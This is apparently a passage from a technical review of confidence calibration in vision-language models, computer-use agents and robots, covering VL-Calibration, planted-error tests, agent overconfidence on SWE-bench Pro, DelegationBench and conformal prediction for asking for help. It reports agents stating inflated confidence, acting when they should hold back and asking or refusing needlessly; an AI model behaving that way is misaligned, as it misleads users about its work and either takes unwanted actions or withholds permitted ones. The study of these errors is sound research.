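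Training can make a model's confidence respond to image damage. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for having different internal confidence on clean and noisy versions of the same image. Before training, its confidence barely changed when they added noise to the image, covered part of it, pixelated it or changed the viewpoint. After training, it fell clearly in all four cases. But calibration error on clean images fell only from 0.65 to 0.62, so confidence can respond to damage and still be far too high.

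### VL-Calibration: separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can answer wrongly because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly about what it read correctly. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) therefore trains a model to state its confidence in each step separately. The model describes what it sees, reasons from the description and answers. It then scores its confidence in the description and in the reasoning, each from 0 to 10.

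With both scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean gives the overall confidence:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

The overall confidence is closer to the lower of the two scores. If a model gives its description 0.2 and its reasoning 1, the overall confidence is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training the visual score is difficult because the data show whether the answer is right but not whether the description is. Xiao and colleagues use an estimate instead. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for the words of its description. They call this change $D$. They also measure the entropy $H$ of those probabilities with the full image. Leaving out a small constant, the visual certainty is

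$$S = \log D - \log H.$$

The score $S$ is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model's uncertainty about the wording is low. Xiao and colleagues then convert $S$ to a value $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the scores of the other responses in the same training batch.

The model writes eight responses to each training question, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

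$$R = y - 2\,(c - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde S)^2.$$

The middle term penalizes misplaced confidence. A wrong answer loses 1.62 points at an overall confidence of 0.9, but only 0.08 at 0.2. The last term moves the visual score towards the estimated certainty. In below-average responses, training penalizes words in the description slightly more if their visual certainty is low.

Visual certainty is an imperfect proxy for accuracy. A model that clearly but wrongly reads an 8 as a 3 could have high visual certainty, because the mistake depends on the image. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, the certainty estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

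The table shows averages over 13 sets of questions, mostly mathematical.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52% → 73% | 0.421 → 0.098 | 0.524 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% → 76% | 0.401 → 0.071 | 0.553 → 0.764 |

Part of the fall in calibration error comes from more accurate answers. If the 4B model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 94% before training. If it had stayed at that level while accuracy rose to 73%, the error would still have fallen to about 0.21. The gain in AUROC is better evidence that the model's confidence estimates improved.

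Splitting the score accounted for little of the improvement. On the 4B model, a competing method that trains a single score had a calibration error of 0.167, and asking it for two scores lowered this only to 0.164. Adding the visual certainty signal lowered the error to 0.121, and the extra penalty for uncertain words lowered it to 0.098.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of questions. The trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. A model that had only learned how often it is right on each type of question wouldn't show such a large drop when the images were removed.

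### Replacing part of the reasoning text

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether the confidence of models trained this way depends on the text they write. They split a response into its visual description, reasoning and answer, then replaced one part and kept the other two. They then measured the probability that the model would give each confidence score from 0 to 10.

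To compare the scores before and after a change, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the two score distributions are identical and 1 if they have no score in common. If a model gives a 9 with 80% probability and an 8 otherwise, and after the change gives each with 50% probability, the divergence is about 0.07. Yang and colleagues count anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. The divergence doesn't depend on how far apart two scores are, so a change from a 9 with 100% probability to an 8 with 100% probability has a divergence of 1, the same as a change to a 0.

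The table shows how often confidence was nearly unchanged on four sets of mathematical questions.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The calibrated model responded less to its visual description than the original, although its training scored that description specifically. The difference was much smaller for the 8B models, with figures of 64–73% before calibration and 70–79% after.

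These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because another model wrote the replacement descriptions and was told to keep them true to the image and consistent with the same answer. Two accurate descriptions of a triangle should get the same confidence. The comparison also puts the calibrated model at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues averaged the divergence over its two scores. If a new description changed only the visual score, as it arguably should, averaging would halve the measured effect. The results for replaced answers are more worrying, because a different answer to the same question should usually change the confidence a lot.

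### Planting a single error

Yang and colleagues built a fairer test, which replaces sound text with flawed text, from 18,295 questions in ten existing benchmarks. For each question, they gave a large model the right answer and had it write a sound description and sound reasoning. They then made three flawed versions: one with a false detail in the description, one with a mistake in the reasoning, and one with a wrong answer.

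To score the results, they calculate the expected confidence $\mu = \sum_c \tfrac{c}{10}P(c)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The paired form of their Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) is the average drop in confidence when a flawed part $x_{\text{bad}}$ takes the place of a sound one $x_{\text{good}}$:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(x_{\text{good}}) - \mu(x_{\text{bad}})\bigr].$$

They calculate the drop in confidence separately for the description, the reasoning and the answer, and average the three. The average drop was 0.059 for the original 4B model and 0.053 after VL-Calibration, a difference well within the margin of error. For the 8B model, it shrank from 0.084 to 0.065. On a ten-point scale, a planted error therefore lowered confidence by less than one point on average. Errors in the visual description generally had the least effect.

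Some of the errors may be too subtle to justify a large drop in confidence. They changed fewer than 2% of the words in a typical description or argument, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model identified the flawed version in only 72–76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The answer also stayed correct when the error was in the description or the reasoning, so a model that can confirm the answer from the image has good reason to stay confident in it. But that reasoning doesn't apply to VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself.

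### Hiding the reasoning text

Yang and colleagues also left each model's own text in place but blocked the model from reading some or all of it when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. This may be because text with random gaps looks like a damaged argument, while an answer with no visible argument looks like an ordinary short reply.

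The other form of their score compares confidence with the model's own text $\tau$ fully visible and fully hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{hidden}})\bigr].$$

The table sets both forms beside the usual measures, averaged over the ten benchmarks.

| | 4B, original | 4B, calibrated | 8B, original | 8B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
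| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

After calibration, hiding the text slightly raised confidence on average. For the 4B model, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.037 to 0.013).

A TGS-self near zero may mean that the model doesn't use its text, as Yang and colleagues conclude, or that the text's positive and negative effects on confidence cancel out. If a model's text raises its confidence by 0.1 when the reasoning is sound and lowers it by 0.1 when the reasoning is flawed, and half its texts are flawed, its TGS-self is zero even though it uses the text as it should. The original models' positive scores might also mean that any argument, good or bad, makes them more confident. Reporting the change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers would show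 which explanation is correct.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) presents evidence that text-only models assess their confidence while generating the answer and merely retrieve that assessment when asked for a number. If vision-language models do the same, hiding the text only while the model writes the number could leave the earlier assessment intact.

### After the model writes "wait"

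The last test uses the models' own reasoning, with no text replaced or hidden. Yang and colleagues searched it for phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake", and found at least one in 22.5% of the original 4B model's texts and 57.2% of the calibrated model's. They made two shortened versions of each of these texts, one ending just before the phrase and the other ending after the sentence containing it. They then added the model's final answer to both versions and compared the confidence.

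Stated confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one. The calibrated model's confidence changed more often, but neither model's confidence fell consistently. In one example, the original model's response contained six expressions of hesitation and a wrong answer, but rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

Confidence shouldn't always drop after a hesitation. If a model first works out 40 degrees, writes "wait", finds its mistake and settles on 50, its confidence in 50 should rise. Yang and colleagues attached the final answer at both points, so their average mixes such corrections with real doubts about that answer. An evaluator could sort the hesitations by whether the next step supports or undermines the final answer, and expect confidence to drop only when that step undermines it.

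### Does confidence come from the image instead?

VL-Calibration's confidence scores separate right from wrong answers fairly well, but they depend only weakly on the text the model writes before giving them. The model may base its confidence directly on the image, the question and the answer. If so, the scores could still be useful, but readers shouldn't treat "vision confidence: 8" as a rating of the description printed above it.

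The experiment with missing images doesn't prove that confidence responds directly to the image. Without an image, the model wrote a new description, and that text may have lowered its confidence. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could swap the image while keeping the text fixed, then keep the original image and add an error to the text. If only the first change lowers confidence, the model is relying on the image.

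Nobody has yet shown whether these results hold for diagnosis, driving or the largest models. Yang and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen3-VL family. InternVL3.5-8B had similarly low scores, but it also contains a Qwen3 language model. Most of the questions were mathematical, where a short argument leads to one right answer. In the replacement tests, another model wrote the text, so its style may have been unfamiliar. On a smaller sample of questions about everyday scenes, the original 8B model responded more strongly to planted errors, with a TGS-pair of 0.145, which fell to 0.011 after VL-Calibration.

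## Scoring an agent's confidence in a whole task

A phone agent or a robot takes dozens of actions, and its user mainly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. The right confidence changes as new screenshots or camera images arrive. An agent ordering a medium black shirt might reasonably start at 70%, rise to 90% when it finds the shirt in stock, and drop to almost zero after paying for the wrong size. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to ask for confidence before, during or after the task.

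### Multiplying the confidence of each step

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If $c_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is right given that all earlier steps were right, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t.$$

Twenty steps at 95% give $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Five steps give 77% and fifty give 8%.

The confidence an agent reports for a step usually isn't conditional on the earlier steps in this way. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that confidence can be well calibrated for every step and still be wrong for the whole task, because mistakes at different steps are correlated. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right in 20-step tasks, and a single mistake makes a task fail. If its mistakes are independent, 36% of the tasks succeed. If they all occur in the 5% of tasks where it misread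 the request, 95% succeed. If every task contains exactly one mistake, none succeed. A step confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Many real tasks can still succeed after a mistake, since an agent can often press "back" after a wrong tap.

The product also depends heavily on the number of steps. If an agent reports 95% confidence at every step, the product is 60% for a 10-step run and 21% for a 30-step run. Failed runs are often longer because the agent keeps trying until it reaches the step limit, so the product can separate failures from successes very well even if the agent's confidence never changes.

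### Random numbers in place of confidence

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tested this by replacing the agent's step confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent, GPT-5.1, worked on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-only simulation), WebShop (a simulated store) and REAL (copies of real websites). It attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each of three prompts. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the prompts.

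| Benchmark | Reported confidences, multiplied | Random numbers, multiplied | 1 / number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.90–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96–0.99 |
| WebShop | 0.78–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.74–0.84 |
| REAL | 0.46–0.66 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, the random numbers did about as well as the real confidences, and simply counting the steps did better than either. On WebShop, the real confidences beat the step count by only 0.02 to 0.05. (The paper's formula is a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length, but random numbers could hardly score above 0.9 that way. The results fit a plain product.)

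On ALFWorld, averaging the step confidences instead of multiplying them lowered the AUROC to 0.64–0.76. The confidence at the final step alone scored 0.85–0.95. This score may also partly reflect length, because an agent that can see a long history of failed attempts has reason to report less confidence.

GPT-5.1's final-step confidence was also much too high. Its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the three prompts and five sets of tasks, which included versions of ALFWorld and WebShop with incomplete instructions.

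Asking for more reports about uncertainty may also have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. The first prompt asked for a confidence at every step, the second also kept these reports in the agent's history, and the third added a separate rating of how much information the request left out. Average success across five models fell from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0%. With at most 2,500 runs per prompt, a drop this small could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 succeeded more often on WebShop when the reports were kept in its history (42% compared with 32%). The study had no version without confidence reports, so it can't measure whether asking for them at all lowers success. An evaluator can avoid the problem by copying the agent's history at a chosen step and asking for confidence only in the copy.

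### Asking before, during and after the task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for one probability that the whole task would succeed, which avoids combining confidence across steps. They used 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent fixes or extends real software, typically by changing about 100 lines across four files. The tasks contain no images, so the results don't show whether an agent can judge how accurately it reads a screen or a road.

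For each task, one copy of a model wrote the code and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the task and the existing software. During the attempt, it saw the work done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to look for faults before giving a probability.

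| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after, looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for faults | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

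All three models were far too confident, and seeing the finished code didn't help them pick out the failures. They did this slightly better before the attempt, but with only 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be sure. Always predicting a model's actual success rate would have given a better Brier score than any of these estimates. For Claude, that constant prediction would score 0.20, and its best set of estimates scored 0.26.

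A model can look calibrated by accident partway through a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as the work progressed, so it must have passed Claude's actual success rate of 27%. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, and at the last two checkpoints they separated the two with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

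Looking for faults sometimes uncovered real problems. In one task, the software had to return an extra identifier for books, and the proposed one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer thought the change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for faults gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

Across all the tasks, the benefit of the fault-finding prompt depended on the model. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt only made it more pessimistic. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues probably fitted and scored this correction on the same 100 tasks, given how small the error is, but Platt scaling is well suited to correcting a uniform shift. Gemini's estimates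 fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the prompt helped both models recognise failures, but neither difference is statistically significant. Each fault-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Another option is to estimate success from a record of the run. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted a logistic regression to features such as the number of steps and how token probabilities changed from step to step. On a set of very hard academic questions, the regression's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so most of the improvement came from matching the agent's low overall success rate.

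### Clicks on a screen

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of confidence measures for agents that work from screenshots. It tests single clicks by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction and checking whether it clicks the right element. It compares 27 measures on four open models and four datasets, and eight of these on three closed models.

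No method was best for every combination of model and dataset. Methods that read the network's activations had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations with open models. These methods don't work with closed models, where some form of stated confidence had the highest AUROC in six of 12. The table gives the AUROC of one form of stated confidence.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
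|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| OSWorld-G | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| UI-Vision | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Gemini's stated confidence was almost perfect on ScreenSpot-V2, but this result may not generalize, because the confidence may have tracked some unusual problem with how Gemini handled those screenshots. Gemini got only 45% of the clicks right on that dataset, while the much smaller open models got 88–96%.

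Kumar and colleagues also used a rank correlation to measure how similarly methods rank in different settings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation averaged 0.71 between pairs of open-model settings and reached 0.97 for one model on two datasets, but it averaged only 0.08 between an open model and the closed ones. A team using a closed model therefore can't choose a method by testing it on an open one.

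Detecting a miss is also different from judging how serious it is. A click just outside a button may do nothing, while a click on "delete" could ruin the task. For the open models, the method that best detected misses was also best at ranking them by distance from the target in only two of 16 combinations.

Because the benchmark covers only single clicks, it can't show whether an agent knows that a whole task is going wrong.

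### Robots that can't state their confidence

Some studies of robot models do measure success over whole tasks with images. Many vision-language-action models can't answer questions about their confidence, so Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, computed it from the probabilities of the action tokens. OpenVLA, for example, chooses seven tokens at each step, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. Before the robot moved, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the tokens chosen for its first step and treated the average as the chance that the task would succeed.

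The tests covered 22 combinations of model and task set in simulation, with 500 trials each. ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The lower (better) figures mostly come from settings where the robot usually succeeds and its token probabilities are usually high. OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of trials on one set of tasks, so always predicting 82.8% would give a Brier score of 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142. The token probabilities scored 0.150, which is slightly worse. In all 22 combinations, always predicting the combination's average success rate would score better than using the token probabilities.

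The probabilities became more informative once the robot was moving. For OpenVLA, the gap in probability between successful and failed trials was usually largest about halfway through and closed near the end. The model may still assign a high probability to its next movement after the robot has knocked over a bottle, so a high action probability no longer suggests that the task will succeed.

### Correcting each part of a movement

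Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the parts of a movement, such as the gripper and the rotation of the wrist. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one curve to the average confidence. Their action-wise version fits a separate curve to each of the $D$ parts and then averages the results:

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

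$p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token for part $d$. $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are fitted on trials with known outcomes, which doesn't change the robot's movements. Using 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing, Zollo and Zemel found that this method lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with ordinary Platt scaling.

Suppose a robot with two parts succeeds in 80% of trials. Its gripper probability varies for reasons unrelated to success, so the curve fitted to it is nearly flat and always gives about 0.80. Its wrist probability is informative, and the curve fitted to it correctly gives 0.95 in some trials and 0.50 in others. Averaging the gripper and wrist values gives 0.875 and 0.65. The correction removes the noise from the gripper, but the averaging pulls both estimates towards 0.80. Some of the improvement in ECE may come from this pull rather than from better detection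 of failures.

Another simple method is to rephrase each instruction several ways and average the resulting confidences, which requires no task outcomes. Zollo and Zemel used 20 rephrasings per instruction and cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one set of tasks.

### Estimating success from internal features

Some newer robot models generate continuous movements and have no action-token probabilities. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how familiar the robot's situation is. It labels every moment in a set of successful demonstrations with a random list of +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to predict these labels from the robot model's activations and the step number. The network's predictions are close to zero where many demonstrations look alike, because the random labels average out, but stay large in rarer situations. Platt scaling then converts the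 size of the predictions into a probability of success.

The table shows results during simulated tasks for $\pi^{0.5}$, a model that succeeded about 91% of the time.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf is by far the best at identifying failures, though task length may account for part of its advantage. The main comparison scores each run at its halfway point. If that means half of each run's own length, failed runs that continue to the time limit are scored at a later step, and VLAConf could use this to identify them because it receives the step number as an input. Without the step number, its Brier score in the main comparison worsened from 0.067 to 0.088.

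Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf in 151 runs on a real robot arm. Its average ECE over three tasks was 0.104. On each task, its Brier score was slightly worse than the score from always predicting that task's success rate. For folding a towel, which succeeded in 24 of 48 runs, VLAConf scored 0.271, while always predicting 50% would have scored 0.250.

### Controls for length, success rate and access to the grading

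An evaluator can control for length by comparing unfinished runs at the same step and including a baseline that uses only the step number. Lin and colleagues did this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline. They also found that pooling all steps can hide overconfidence late in a task. If 100 runs reach step 5 but only 10 reach step 40, a 50-point error at step 40 adds less than 5 points to the pooled average.

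Each task needs its own success-rate baseline. Suppose a robot places a cup correctly in 48 of 50 runs and folds a towel correctly in 25 of 50. A method that gives high confidence for every cup and low confidence for every towel has an AUROC of about 0.79 on the combined runs, even though it doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones within either task.

The agent estimating success must also not see the grading. Kaddour and colleagues gave their reviewers read-only access to keep them from seeing the test results. A simulator can reveal the grade less obviously. If it stops as soon as a task succeeds, any run that reaches the time limit has failed, so the evaluator should collect confidence well before then.

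## Testing whether doubt makes a system ask, stop or hand over

A low estimate of success is useful only if it changes what an agent does next. An agent that estimates a 40% chance of success and spends the user's money anyway is no safer than one that made no estimate. The first agent could instead ask the user, stop and explain the problem, or hand the task to a person. An evaluator can test for this by varying how much a request leaves unspecified and recording how the system responds.

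### Matched requests and two kinds of error

Suppose an agent can buy a medium black shirt from an online shop. The evaluator writes three requests and keeps everything else the same. One clearly asks for the medium shirt, one leaves out the size, and one asks for a size the shop doesn't stock.

| Request | Good response | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Buy the shirt | Asking or stopping needlessly, buying the wrong shirt |
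| Underspecified | Ask for the size | Guessing the size |
| Impossible | Stop and explain | Buying a different shirt, searching until time runs out |

The evaluator then counts needed questions, needless questions, wrong actions and correct stops, such as declining to give a diagnosis when the photograph is missing. An agent that asks before every step would look perfect if the evaluator reported only wrong actions, such as buying the wrong shirt, and so would an agent that never asks if the evaluator reported only needless questions.

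*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, measures only how many of the needed questions an agent asks. It doesn't penalize extra questions, because its tasks often have several valid solutions and an extra question may be reasonable. As a result, an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both kinds of error in ten language models. In each of its 156 text-only scenarios, an agent is about to take an action such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The table compares four of the models with the majority view of three annotators. The top two rows follow by definition.

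| | Acted when it should have held back | Held back when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 100% | 0% |
| Always ask | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% |

The annotators split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios behind these figures, so some of the "errors" are reasonable disagreements.

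Matched requests also reveal when a system scores well by relying on superficial cues. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that chooses a response based on keywords, such as risky-sounding words. It agreed with the annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs (19%) where the two scenarios differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. The models responded to the change in 46–71% of the pairs.

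These results come from asking models to judge a proposed action. When Pochampally gave the models simulated tools and had them do the tasks themselves, all ten were less likely to stop and ask. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Testing whether an agent will ask therefore requires having it carry out the task.

### When a question is worth its cost

The rule for when a clinic should review a diagnosis assumed that the review always finds the right answer. A user's reply may leave some doubt. Let $p$ be the probability that acting now gives the user what they want, and $r$ the probability after they have answered a question. If a mistake costs $M$ and a question costs $Q$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)M$, and asking has an expected cost of $Q + (1-r)M$. Asking is cheaper when

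$$r - p > \frac{Q}{M}.$$

If the reply removes all doubt, $r = 1$ and this becomes the clinic's rule, which is to ask whenever $p$ is below $1 - Q/M$. For example, if returning a wrong shirt is 20 times as much trouble as answering a question, the threshold is 95%. If the shop's sizes are unreliable and the agent would be right only 90% of the time even after hearing the size, the threshold drops to 85%.

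Stopping also carries a loss, $S$, because the task remains undone. The agent should choose whichever of the three options has the smallest loss. If the shirt doesn't exist and no reply could change that, $p$ and $r$ are both zero. Acting is then sure to be a mistake, and asking first only adds to the loss, so stopping is best as long as $S$ is less than $M$.

The right threshold varies from one action to the next, even within a task. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Mistakenly moving a thumbnail to the Trash does very little harm, because the user can restore it for 30 days. If that harm is smaller than the burden of answering a question, the agent should never ask. Deleting the same thumbnail permanently raises $M$, and therefore the threshold.

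All this requires a trustworthy $p$. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that reports 97% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will never ask. One solution is to calibrate its confidence first.

### Conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to set the threshold that works even if the model's probabilities are wrong. In one example, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, and a method called conformal prediction uses these probabilities to make a shortlist. If the shortlist has exactly one option, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks for help.

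To decide which options make the shortlist, Ren and colleagues collect $N$ earlier cases in which they know the right option. The score of each case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model almost ruled it out. With $\epsilon$ for the error rate that the user will accept, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

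With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.85. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The table gives invented probabilities for two instructions.

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | **0.55** | **0.91** |
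| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | **0.30** | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Two options pass for the vague instruction, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. Only one passes for the clear instruction, so the robot acts.

The method works for the same reason as the rank test for driving forecasts. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are in order. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right option is on the shortlist. In general,

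$$\Pr(\text{right option is on the shortlist}) \geq 1 - \epsilon.$$

If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot will choose the right step at least 90% of the time.

A poor model can meet the same target by asking more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, the plans still met the target of 85%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM 2. Low error rates also require more calibration cases, at least 99 for an error rate of 1%. With only 19, the threshold would have to be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

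For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each earlier task by the step where the right option had its lowest probability, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence of choices. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The target was 75%, and the arm completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues don't report how many of those questions were needed.

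### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% in the bowl example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 19 calibration cases, about one set in twelve would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter setting, so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over different kinds of scene. Suppose nine out of ten requests are easy, and the right option makes the shortlist in 98% of them. Even if it makes the shortlist in only 18% of the hard requests, the overall rate is still 90%. If the robot moves to a new kitchen with different objects and habits, the new cases no longer resemble the old ones and the guarantee doesn't apply.

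The guarantee also treats all mistakes alike. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.90 and the plastic bowl 0.10, only the metal bowl passes and the robot microwaves it without asking. If a fire is more than ten times as bad as asking a question, the robot should have asked under the cost rule.

It also does not cover the robot's movements. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only about 76% of the tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by using complete runs to set the threshold for asking, so a run counts as a failure if the robot chooses correctly but drops the bowl.

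*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that lets a robot detect when it can't do what the user wants. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then gives a probability to each description and to "none of the above", and the system uses these probabilities to shortlist options. If the shortlist contains only one movement, the robot makes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot hands control to a person. The researchers tested these three situations separately, so their results show whether the robot asks when it should, as well as how often it asks.

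Raw probabilities from the vision-language model were so overconfident that conformal prediction had to keep too many options, and the robot asked for help too often. It did better when the model first listed what the user might mean. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand", and all ten candidate movements put it in the right-hand hole. If the model has listed the possibility that the user is left-handed, it will give some probability to "none of the above". With calibration and questions, success on ambiguous instructions was 15 percentage points higher than with an uncalibrated version, but there were only 20 such trials, so the difference was three successes.

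### A monitor for planned paths

Averages are especially misleading for rare events such as collisions. If 5% of a car's planned paths would cause a crash, a monitor that labels every path safe is right 95% of the time and meets an overall target of 90%.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, therefore calibrate safe and unsafe paths separately. Their monitor receives a picture from the car's front camera with the planned path drawn on it. It has to judge whether following that path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. It estimates the risk with a small classifier trained on the activations of a vision-language model, and raises an alarm if "unsafe" is on the shortlist. The intended guarantee is

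$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{the path would cause a collision}) \geq 0.9.$$

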